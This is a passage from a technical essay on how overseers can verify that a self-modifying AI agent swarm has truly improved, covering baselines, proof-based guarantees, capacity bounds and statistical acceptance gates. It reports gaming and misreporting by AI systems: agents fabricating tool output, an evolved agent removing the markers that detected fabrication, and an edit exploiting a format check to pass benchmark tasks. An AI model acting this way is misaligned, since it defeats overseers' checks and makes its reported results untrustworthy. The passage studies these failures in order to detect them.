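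In a simulated chase, a pursuer's score depends on the evaders it faces. If both sides improve at the same rate, the scores stay flat, just as they would if neither side had changed. A pursuer can also score higher because the evaders have got worse. Researchers who study coevolution, in which two or more populations adapt to each other, call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) addresses the problem.

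To compare scores across generations, Cliff and Miller stored the best individuals of every generation and tested later ones against opponents from earlier generations. For example, pursuers from generations 10, 20 and 30 can be compared if they all chase the same evaders from generation 5.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier opponents as well) and global progress (against new ones). They write that experiments up to then had not shown long-term global progress, and that populations most commonly ended up in a cycle of abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. The bridge swarm could get into such a cycle if the searcher's only goal were the checker's approval. The searcher might start to write more confidently, and the checker might learn to reject confident drafts. The searcher might then switch to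 long lists of sources until the checker learned to reject those, and confident writing would work again. Each change would raise the approval rate for a while, but the answers might never become more accurate.

Stored opponents can also help during training. AlphaStar, a system that plays a real-time strategy game, trained against its past versions so that it would not forget how to beat them. It also trained against agents that targeted its weaknesses, as Zong and colleagues describe. But beating stored opponents shows only historical progress, because an opponent from outside the swarm's history may still beat it. Questions with independently verified answers would test the bridge swarm better than any earlier checker could.

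### What to compare the swarm with

Even on a fixed test, a score of 78% means little without another score to compare it with. The obvious baseline is the unchanged swarm, which the overseer should run again alongside the new version instead of reusing its old score. If a provider updates the agents' model in April, the May version may do better than the March version did even if the edits to the swarm were useless.

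The old version should also be allowed to use as many tokens as the new one. With 60,000 tokens per question, the original bridge swarm could answer each question three times and submit the majority answer. Suppose it has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question with official counts and a 40% chance on each of the others. At least two of its three attempts would then be right 97% of the time on the first kind of question and 35% of the time on the second, for an overall score of 72%. The new version's 78% is still higher, but it would not have beaten the old version if it had risen only to 72%.

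Extra attempts help much more if somebody can pick out the right answer. In *HarnessX*, a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would score 84% by that rule. A swarm that has to submit one answer can't be expected to do as well in real use.

The third baseline is a single agent with the same budget, which shows whether a swarm is worthwhile at all. Hwang and colleagues compared their swarms with a strong agent learning alone, but the two did not use equal budgets. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set equal limits on thinking tokens, which cover intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. They tested four models on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks that require combining several facts.

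The experiment compared five kinds of swarm. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts in parallel. In the roles design, a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers all work on the whole question. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble design, a judge picks one of several independent answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models and benchmarks.

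| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens the models barely reason, so that row is little evidence about either approach. At 1,000 the single agent outperforms every swarm design, and at 10,000 three of the designs almost match it. Actual token use differed even though the limits were equal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the single agent typically used about half as many thinking tokens as the sequential swarm.

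Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If C is everything a single agent can see, Y is the right answer, and the messages M between agents are produced from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing information on can lose some of it but can't add any. An ideal single agent could therefore always do at least as well as a swarm that relies on the messages. Real models don't make perfect use of what they see, and this gives swarms an opening. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential swarm did better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead.

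There are also exceptions to the averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate beat the standard single agent on MuSiQue by 3 to 5 points at all six limits tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the sequential swarm solved 72 MuSiQue questions that the single agent got wrong, but missed 124 that the single agent solved.

None of these swarms used tools or changed themselves, and the questions were short. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* cites evidence that groups can help when the material is too long for one agent. The results are still a good reason to require comparing an evolved swarm with a single agent, but they don't prove that the swarm will do worse.

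If the members differ in ability, the best member is another natural baseline. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, four agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On four of five benchmarks, the swarms scored between half a point and two points below their best member, which is negligible with 100 problems per benchmark. On the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, they scored 10.5 points below. The swarms beat a majority vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, so discussion helped beyond the benefit of collecting several answers.

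Pappu and colleagues report a much larger shortfall, 6.3% to 41.1%, because they use a stricter comparison, measuring the swarms against an ideal that solves every problem at least one member can solve alone. This ideal also gets credit for lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time. The figures are for swarms that did not know who their expert was, although the abstract gives the impression that they did. When Pappu and colleagues told the agents who was most expert on each problem, which nobody would know in ordinary use, the swarms beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points.

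The ranking tasks, such as ordering items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck, are stronger evidence that swarms really fail to use expertise. One agent had all the expert information and the others knew which agent it was, but the swarms' errors were still 59% to 82% larger than the expert's own. These swarms ran on two small, older models, and stronger models may defer to the expert more readily.

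### Scores that rise without the intended gain

A swarm can pass all of these comparisons and still not improve in the way the overseer wanted, because an edit can raise the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

A system can score better without improving if it disables the measurement. Coding agents, for example, sometimes claim to have run a tool and make up its output. The Darwin Gödel Machine used markers in its agents' records to detect this. When given the goal of reducing made-up output, the system produced an agent that removed the markers. The detector could then no longer find made-up output, whether or not the agent still produced it.

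The same could happen in the bridge swarm if the overseer counted estimates by searching the drafts for "est." and rewarded a low count. The searcher could bring the count to zero by leaving out the label. To detect this, the overseer can include ten questions for which only estimates exist. If the count for those questions is two instead of ten, the search is no longer reliable, and a low count elsewhere doesn't show that the drafts contain few estimates.

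In *HarnessX*, the answer checker stayed intact, but one edit let the agent pass some GAIA tasks by exploiting the format check. The accompanying rise from 74.8% to 79.6% is about five more solved tasks out of 103. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the newly solved tasks came from the exploit, but even one or two would be a large part of the gain.

The system's step for criticising edits was meant to catch such exploits, but it missed this one. The gate tests only whether an edit breaks tasks that the agent used to solve, so it doesn't catch an edit that adds a false success.

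The exploit may also have affected the paper's main result. The best GAIA score reported for this model, 83.5%, came in round 11, one round after the edit and one round before the system restricted the tool. If both figures come from the same run, as they appear to, some of the reported 9.7-point gain may be false.

An overseer could have looked for the problem without reading the whole round. The traces of five GAIA tasks come to roughly half a million tokens, which would take about 24 hours to read, compared with 500 for the whole round. Checking only whether each new answer appears in a source the agent opened would take much less time. If a correct answer appears in none of them, the agent may have calculated it rather than cheated, but its trace is worth reading first.

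## Whether a change can be guaranteed before it is made

An overseer can compare scores only after the edited swarm has run, and the scores may mislead. A stricter overseer could refuse any edit that lacks a guarantee. Researchers have studied two kinds of guarantee: a proof that the edit will help, and a statistical limit on how far a test result can be from the true value.

### The Gödel machine

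The strictest standard comes from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)

Here u is expected utility, for instance the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life, minus a penalty for computing time. If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. The proof doesn't have to calculate the utility of either choice. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, a short argument may show that the time saved outweighs the time needed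 to install the rewrite.

Every proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and the environment. The environment axioms can specify only that events follow one of a given set of probability distributions, but they have to be true. Suppose the bridge swarm worked this way, with an axiom that a certain website publishes only official counts. The chair could then prove that relying on this site saves time without reducing accuracy. If the site also publishes estimates, the edit is harmful even though the proof is valid.

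Proving in advance that a change will improve a swarm of language models would require axioms that cover how the models respond to a reworded instruction and what web pages will contain. A model's weights are exact numbers, so one could write down what it computes, but nobody knows how to prove from that description that one wording produces more correct answers than another.

The search is impractical too. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries many proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 50 instructions and the program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, its share can be 1 in 50²⁰. The search could then take about 10³⁴ times as long as running that program alone. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after it finds a first proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, uses tests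 instead of a proof.

Rice's theorem, from computability theory, shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber responds that a machine with a limited lifetime needs proofs about particular rewrites, which may exist even if no method works for all programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies limits similar to Rice's on comparing an agent with its proposed modification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no bounded verification scheme deserves unconditional trust while a system keeps changing, but it separates this from whether a particular system is insecure. These results leave room for proofs about single edits, though they don't help anyone find them.

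### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, remains even if the axioms are true and proofs are easy to find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares worked it out for a simple agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

The agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof that the alternative does at least as well. The proof must be in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The agent now considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It would like to approve this successor by the following argument.

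1. The successor will either take its default action or act on a proof in T that another action is at least as good. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor will never do worse than its default.

An overseer who believes that T proves only truths can accept this argument. But the agent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove the second step in T. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", it needs

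□φ → φ

for every statement φ about how good the successor's actions are. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. This holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic. A theory that proved the second step for every φ would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. Restricting φ to the successor's actions doesn't help. In Fallenstein and Soares' model, the agent could then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst action available.

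The agent could instead prove that each of its successor's future actions is good, but it would have to work out those actions in advance. *New report* (2015), which announces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as that successor. So the agent rejects even rewrites that look obviously safe to a person.

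Adding an axiom that the agent's own proofs are true makes things worse. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent from bad reasoning, and a good solution has to remove the obstacle without causing the paradox.

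### What the replies give up

One reply is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be a standard theory of mathematics, and let each later theory add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one justifies trust in the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. The trust covers only statements about every time t that a computation can check for any particular t, such as "at every time t, the agent has not yet destroyed the world". These statements can express some safety properties and, if rewards are computable and count for less the later they come, comparisons of total reward.

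Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem, due to Critch, for searches that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and the same problem returns once the limit is large enough. This version can also help agents trust each other. If two copies of a program each cooperate only when they can prove that the other will, and the limit is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate. But they have to read each other's complete code and prove what it will do, which agents built on language models can't do.

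Logical induction replaces certainty with probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept missing a pattern that is easy to compute, a trader could keep profiting from the mistake.

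Such a reasoner comes to trust its own later conclusions. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the paper, gives an example in which the reasoner is asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely. It answers at least 95%, even if it currently thinks the statement is unlikely. The exception is a statement such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the reasoner learns that the later probability will be exactly 50%, it knows that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids this case by giving the reasoner slightly imprecise information about its later beliefs.

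Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees behind this trust hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that their algorithm is inefficient and does not make decisions. The theorem also concerns the same reasoner's later beliefs, so it doesn't justify replacing that reasoner with a redesigned one. An earlier attempt to use probabilities, by Christiano and others, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The obstacle still affects current work, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

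### Keeping the checker fixed

An overseer can avoid much of the problem by preventing the agents from changing the checker. The overseer then trusts the checker to verify a proof submitted with each edit, so no agent has to prove that its successors will reason correctly.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example in which programs can change the interpreter that runs them. The interpreter accepts a change only with a proof that earlier programs will keep their meaning, and Lean, a mechanical proof checker, verifies the proof. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the three numbers and returns 24, while (+ 1 2) still returns 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. In this design, a language model could write both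 the change and the proof, and nobody would have to trust the model.

The guarantee is narrow, since a useless change can pass if it does not affect earlier programs. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own theorem-proving code. A fixed program rechecks every proof, regardless of whether the agents report success. This ensures that the proofs it counts are valid, but the next version of an agent may still find fewer of them.

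For the bridge swarm, a fixed program could guarantee that no answer goes out without an approval message from the checker, but not that the checker read the draft carefully.

### Limits on what the swarm can become

A statistical guarantee limits how far a measured error rate can be from the true one. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows under what conditions a system that changes itself can keep such a guarantee.

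Whether a change can be guaranteed before it is made depends on capacity, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. The main measure here is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the bridge swarm's checker can choose an age limit and rejects every source older than that. This family of rules has a VC dimension of 1 because it can accept or reject any single source, but it can't reject the newer of two sources while accepting the older.

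If the checker can instead reject a source whenever a polynomial in its age is positive, the capacity is the polynomial's degree plus one. With degree 19, the checker can fit any verdicts on 20 sources of different ages, even verdicts decided by coin toss, so its perfect record on those 20 would be no evidence about the next source.

A self-modifying swarm can also change the family of rules it chooses from. If it raises the degree whenever doing so fits past cases better, each edit looks like an improvement while capacity grows without limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the rules that the system could reach through edits that its own procedure would accept. They prove that the system keeps learning guarantees that hold for any mix of tasks if and only if this whole collection has a finite capacity K. Limiting the capacity at each moment is not enough. For example, a checker that always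 uses one lookup table has capacity 0 at any moment, but if it can switch to any other table, the collection has unlimited capacity.

With a finite K, the following holds for every rule in the collection at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|true error − measured error| ≤ c√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of test cases and c is a fixed constant. The test cases must come independently from one unchanging distribution, and the loss from each error must be bounded. The overseer must fix the collection before seeing the test results. Only one kind of component can change at a time, unless K covers all the combinations.

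Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn this into an acceptance gate with two conditions. A new design must belong to a collection fixed in advance with capacity at most K, and its measured error must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the current design's, where ε is the right-hand side of the formula and τ is the true improvement the overseer wants. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, however many edits the system tries, because the formula covers the whole collection.

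If K = 7, δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, c = 1, then with 1,000 test cases ε is √(10/1,000), or ten percentage points, and the gate accepts only edits that reduce measured error by more than 20 points. It would reject the bridge swarm's rise from 70% to 78%. To accept an eight-point gain as proof of a true gain of two points, the overseer needs an ε of three points, which takes about 11,000 test cases. The gate also limits the number of edits to at most 15 if the swarm starts with a 30% error rate and each accepted edit removes at least two points.

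A real swarm's capacity could be far larger than 7. Suppose its models are fixed and always give the same output for the same input, so that only its files can change. Files totalling 1,000 eight-bit characters, less than a page of text, can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ forms. A collection of N rules has a capacity of at most log₂ N, so K could be as high as 8,000. Even with an ε of ten points, the overseer would then need about 800,000 test cases. The true capacity is probably much smaller, because many wordings have the same effect, but the overseer would need a way to prove this.

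A system can still learn without the guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that modern models often do far better on new cases than such worst-case limits suggest. Their gate works only if the system can't weaken it. They propose that any edit to the gate must preserve the same limit on capacity, but acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of protecting the gate.

### Two correct agents and a wrong answer

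Limits on individual agents may not limit the swarm. If each of the three agents has at most 1,000 characters of files, the previous calculation gives the swarm a capacity of at most 24,000. But if the swarm can keep adding agents, its capacity has no limit, even if every agent stays within 1,000 characters. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore call for a limit on everything the parts can become together, and regard computing one that remains valid when parts combine as an open problem.

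The assumption that the distribution does not change is also harder to meet inside a swarm. Even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions, changing the searcher's instructions changes the drafts that the checker receives. Testing the checker on the old searcher's drafts therefore does not guarantee how it will perform on the new searcher's drafts.

Proofs have a similar gap, because each agent can meet its own specification while the swarm gives a wrong answer. Suppose somebody asks the bridge swarm how many vehicles per lane a four-lane bridge carries each day. The official source lists 20,000 vehicles a day in one direction, and traffic is equal in both directions. The right answer is therefore 10,000, but the swarm has been answering 5,000.

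Under the new specifications, the searcher must report the total for both directions and copy the source's label, and the chair must double any figure labeled "one-way" before dividing by the number of lanes. Both agents follow their specifications perfectly.

| | Old chair | New chair |
|---|---|---|
| Old searcher | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| New searcher | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Either edit alone corrects the answer. With both, the searcher doubles the figure and sends "40,000, one-way", the chair doubles it again, and the answer is twice what it should be. Proving that each agent follows its specification would not reveal the error, because neither specification makes clear whether "one-way" describes the source or the number in the message.

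A specification of the whole swarm would have to state what the final answer must be, which in the example is the total daily traffic divided by the number of lanes. It would also have to define every label and unit in the messages. For each agent, it would list what the agent may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Another agent or a fixed program would have to guarantee each assumption. In the example, the chair assumes that nobody has yet doubled a figure labeled "one-way", but the searcher's specification doesn't guarantee this.

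The specification must also require the swarm to finish. Suppose the searcher waits for the checker to approve a source before sending a figure, and the checker waits to see the figure before approving the source. Neither agent lets a bad figure through, but the swarm never answers. This resembles the procrastination paradox, in which each step seems justified but the task remains undone.

Finally, the specification has to identify the members, links and permissions it covers. If an agent can receive figures through an undeclared notes file, a guarantee about the official messages may not apply to those figures. The guarantee may also not apply if a second searcher joins and uses the labels differently.

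With such a specification, the overseer wouldn't have to prove everything again after each edit. If the edited agent still guarantees everything it did before and assumes nothing new, the rest of the proof stands. A fixed program can enforce some of these conditions, such as limits on who may send messages and the requirement that every figure have a label. The overseer still needs tests to check whether the label is correct, because that depends on how a language model reads a web page.

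## What evidence shows that a change helped

Suppose the overseer of the bridge swarm tests a new instruction on 40 questions, and the number of correct answers rises from 28 to 30. The instruction may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance. A swarm that edits itself after every task faces this uncertainty each time, usually with no person to judge the result, so a lot depends on the acceptance gate, the test a change must pass to be kept.

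### Keeping every edit that raises the score

The simplest gate keeps an edit if the new version scores higher than the old one. To see how often this leads to a false acceptance, take an edit that does nothing at all. The two versions are then interchangeable, so whenever their scores differ, each is equally likely to be ahead. If π is the probability of a tie, the gate keeps the useless edit with probability

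(1 − π)/2

as *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of acceptance gates, points out. If one test in ten ends in a tie, the probability is 45%, and the gate keeps 22 or 23 out of 50 useless edits. A stricter version of the rule splits the test tasks in half and requires the score to rise on at least one half and fall on neither. By the calculation in *Masked Erosion*, it can still keep up to a third of useless edits.

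These figures assume that the gate retests the old version each time. A gate that compares each new score with the old version's recorded score keeps fewer useless edits, because every lucky result makes the record harder to beat, but the record then overstates how good the swarm is. If the bridge swarm has a 70% chance of answering each of the 40 questions correctly, and 50 useless edits follow, the best of the 51 scores will be about 85% on average. The overseer would see a gain of about 15 points in a swarm that has not improved, and an edit that really added five points would probably fail to beat the record.

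### How many false acceptances to expect

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this problem in a single agent that rewrites its own instructions. The agent ran on small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and solved school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit, and the gate tested it on the same 40 problems. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems that the gate never used.

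In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied at random. The simple gate kept edits anyway.

| Model size (parameters) | Edits kept per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

Most of these edits seem to have been useless rather than harmful. The largest model lost no accuracy even though every edit it kept was a false acceptance. The middle model's loss is uncertain, because it varied by 7 points between the three runs. Some of the false-acceptance labels may also be wrong, since 120 problems are too few to detect a gain of one or two points. An overseer would still have to read 13 to 21 changes per run, nearly all made for no good reason.

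These are very small models by current standards, and the agent could edit only its prompt. A larger model may give steadier answers, which would make ties more common and let useless edits pass less often. But the noise doesn't disappear with size. The Qwen models in AGORA have about ten times as many parameters as the largest one here, and about a third of their results on the gate's problems still changed when Hwang and colleagues reran the same swarm.

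### Betting on the tasks that differ

ZayxShawn proposes a gate, also called PACE, that treats the comparison as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the gate counts only the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which is better. If the edit is useless, each counted task is like a fair coin toss, and the new version has an even chance of winning it.

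The gate starts with evidence E = 1 and bets half of E on the new version in each comparison, so a win multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. A useless edit is as likely to win as to lose, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and E has no tendency to grow. The gate keeps the edit as soon as E reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of keeping a useless edit to 1 in 20. Testing a useless edit is like a gambler starting with one dollar, making only fair bets and stopping on reaching 20 dollars. If the chance of reaching 20 dollars were above 1 in 20, the gambler would finish with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible with fair bets. A harmful edit is like worse than fair odds, so the chance of keeping it is even lower. The limit holds however often the gate checks the evidence, so the test can stop early when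 the result is clear.

Seven straight wins bring E to 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, which is too low for the gate to keep the edit. An eighth win brings it to 25.6, which is enough. With one loss, the edit needs ten wins, because nine bring E only to 19.2. With two losses it needs eleven wins, and with three it needs thirteen.

The gate can thus keep one edit and reject another with the same total score. Suppose the bridge swarm rises from 70 to 78 correct answers out of 100. If the new version wins eight questions and loses none, the gate keeps the edit. If it wins 15 and loses seven, E ends at only 3.4, and the gate rejects the edit unless enough of the wins came early.

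In the experiment without a large improvement available, PACE kept fewer than one edit per run. A gate that rejected everything would also have done well there, so a second experiment included a real improvement. The agent started with a harmful instruction, and one of the possible edits removed it. PACE kept only that edit in all five runs, while the simple gate also kept edits that didn't help. Both gates raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. When the starting instruction was less harmful, PACE recovered 14 of about 18 lost points. The simple gate recovered all 18 but also kept edits that didn't help.

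A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well as PACE in both main experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the versions task by task and requiring strong evidence. The betting mainly reduces the number of tests, by about 18% compared with the simple gate.

### Real improvements that the bet misses

A stake of one half suits large improvements. A win and a loss together multiply E by 0.75, so E tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63% of the tasks that differ. An edit that wins 60% of those tasks is a real improvement, but PACE would keep it less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks.

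A smaller stake works better for such edits. With a stake of one fifth, E would typically reach 20 after about 150 differing tasks. If the two versions differ on one task in five, the gate needs about 750 tasks to detect this four-point gain. An overseer with only 40 tasks can't detect it reliably with any gate, so reporting that the test was too small is more accurate than reporting that the edit did not help.

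Some overseers will also want to count a loss more heavily than a win, because users may already depend on the answers that an edit spoils. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a paired gate. If a loss counts λ times as much as a win, the results must show that the new version wins more than λ/(1 + λ) of the tasks on which the two versions differ, which is two-thirds when λ = 2. When wins and losses count equally (λ = 1), eight wins and no losses pass, since a fair coin would produce this only 0.4% of the time. Five wins and three losses fail, because a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The gate also limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

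Wang, Xia and colleagues compared this gate with SkillOpt's original rule, which keeps a skill if its average score rises. They tested four open models, much newer than those in PACE, on five benchmarks, for a total of 20 settings. With this gate, accepted edits broke a smaller share of previously solved tasks in 19 settings, and the final score was the highest in all 20. The scores are more informative, because a gate that rejects edits that break many tasks will naturally show less breakage. Some breakage under any gate may also be random, since some solved tasks would fail on a second attempt even with the old skill.

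### The arithmetic of AGORA's gate

PACE rejects an edit unless there is strong evidence that it helps, whereas AGORA's gate for changes to the swarm keeps them unless there is evidence of harm. The old and revised swarms each attempt the same 20 problems. If the old swarm solves 10, the gate undoes the changes only if the revised swarm solves 8 or fewer. Hwang and colleagues chose this limit by undoing changes only when the chance of scoring that low would be at most 30% if the true success rate were still 50%. That chance is 25% for a score of 8 or fewer and 41% for 9 or fewer.

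A swarm must solve at least nine problems to pass the gate, so an unchanged swarm with a true solve rate of 50% fails 25% of the time. If the changes lower that rate to 40%, the revised swarm still passes 40% of the time, and at 30% it passes about 11% of the time.

The old swarm's score is also partly luck. Even if its true rate is 50%, it could easily solve 8 or 12 problems instead of 10. The gate treats the observed score as the true rate, with the following results.

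| Problems solved by the old swarm | Gate undoes the changes at | Chance of undoing changes that make no difference | Chance of keeping changes that lower the true rate to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 or fewer | 6% | 75% |
| 10 | 8 or fewer | 25% | 40% |
| 12 | 10 or fewer | 59% | 13% |

These figures assume that every problem is a fair coin toss for the old swarm. If so, half of the results would change when the same swarm runs again, but Hwang and colleagues saw only a third change, so real problems are somewhat more predictable. Correcting for this lowers the 25% to about 21% and barely changes the 40%. To keep both kinds of error below 5% for a fall from 50% to 40%, a gate would need roughly 500 problems for each version.

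Hwang and colleagues chose a lenient gate because they wanted to block only clear harm and otherwise respect the swarm's decisions, and because with 20 problems a strict gate would rarely have caught real harm. That is reasonable for an experiment on how swarms make decisions. But passing this gate is only weak evidence that a change helped, so an overseer shouldn't take "passed the held-out test" to mean that the swarm improved.

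AGORA's gate for individual skills under SkillOpt requires evidence of improvement but has the same weakness. If the current skill solved 10 of the 20 problems, a new one must solve at least 12. A new skill that is no better than the current one passes 25% of the time, compared with at most 5% under PACE.

### When the same test decides many edits

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each edit, not for the whole run. If the agents propose 50 useless edits, PACE may keep two or three on average, and the chance that it keeps at least one can be very high. The limit also assumes that the edit does not depend on the test tasks, which may be untrue when agents have seen earlier results. For example, if three of the bridge swarm's test questions concern the same toll bridge, the searcher might add a note about that bridge. The score would rise on those three questions, but answers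 about other bridges would not improve.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE that accounts for all of this. It also corrects for choosing the best of several candidates in a round, which favours lucky ones. The agents may learn anything from practice tasks, but after a test they are told only which edit, if any, the gate kept, and not the scores, answers or traces.

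This restriction makes it possible to count the ways the test can influence the agents. If they propose one edit per round, ten rounds of "kept" or "rejected" can produce at most 1,024 histories. Given the agents' practice data and random choices, each history determines what they propose next. The gate can therefore use a threshold strict enough to account for every edit that could arise, as if all of them had been listed before the test.

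In round t, with K candidates per round and p edits already kept, REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here α is the error probability for the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the t − 1 earlier rounds ended with an accepted edit. A paired test like the ones above uses part of δ, and a cautious estimate of the size of the improvement uses the rest.

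Suppose α is 5%, the bridge swarm proposes one edit per round, and half of δ goes to the paired test. In the first round δ is 1.25%, and eight straight wins are enough. By the tenth round, after two accepted edits, δ is about one in a million, and the gate requires 21 straight wins. These thresholds let the overseer be 95% confident that every edit kept during the run is a real improvement on the kinds of task that the test set represents. This holds only if the test set is a fresh random sample and the agents learn nothing about it except the gate's decisions.

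In the experiments, a language model proposed changes to programs that predict the type of forest on a piece of land, not to swarms. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table shows four of the gates they compared, with 2,000 test examples and 30 runs each.

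| Gate | Edits kept per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test with a 5% limit for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Paired test with 5% divided equally among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Under the worst gate tested, up to 20.7% of accepted edits were false acceptances. REUSE made no false acceptances in the 60 runs with either 2,000 or 10,000 test examples, but its final gain was no larger than that of the simple gate that made 75. Falsely accepted edits did little lasting damage in this setting, and the advantage of REUSE is that an overseer can rely on each accepted edit.

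Equal division also made no false acceptances, even though it does not correct for agents adapting to earlier results. The experiment therefore does not show that this correction was necessary, and only the proof supports it. REUSE probably gained more than equal division because it uses more of its error allowance early, when large improvements are still available.

The number of test examples is the main obstacle to using REUSE on a swarm. A forest classifier can label 2,000 examples with little compute, but the bridge swarm uses 20,000 tokens per question, so testing the old and new versions on 2,000 questions would take 80 million tokens for a single edit. Such a swarm would have to test fewer edits, perhaps by first letting the agents choose their best candidate on practice tasks. REUSE allows this and then applies the less strict threshold for K = 1.

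### Agents that score their own progress

All of these gates depend on a judgment of which version succeeded on each task. If the agents make that judgment themselves, even a careful statistical test may show only that they rate their own work highly.

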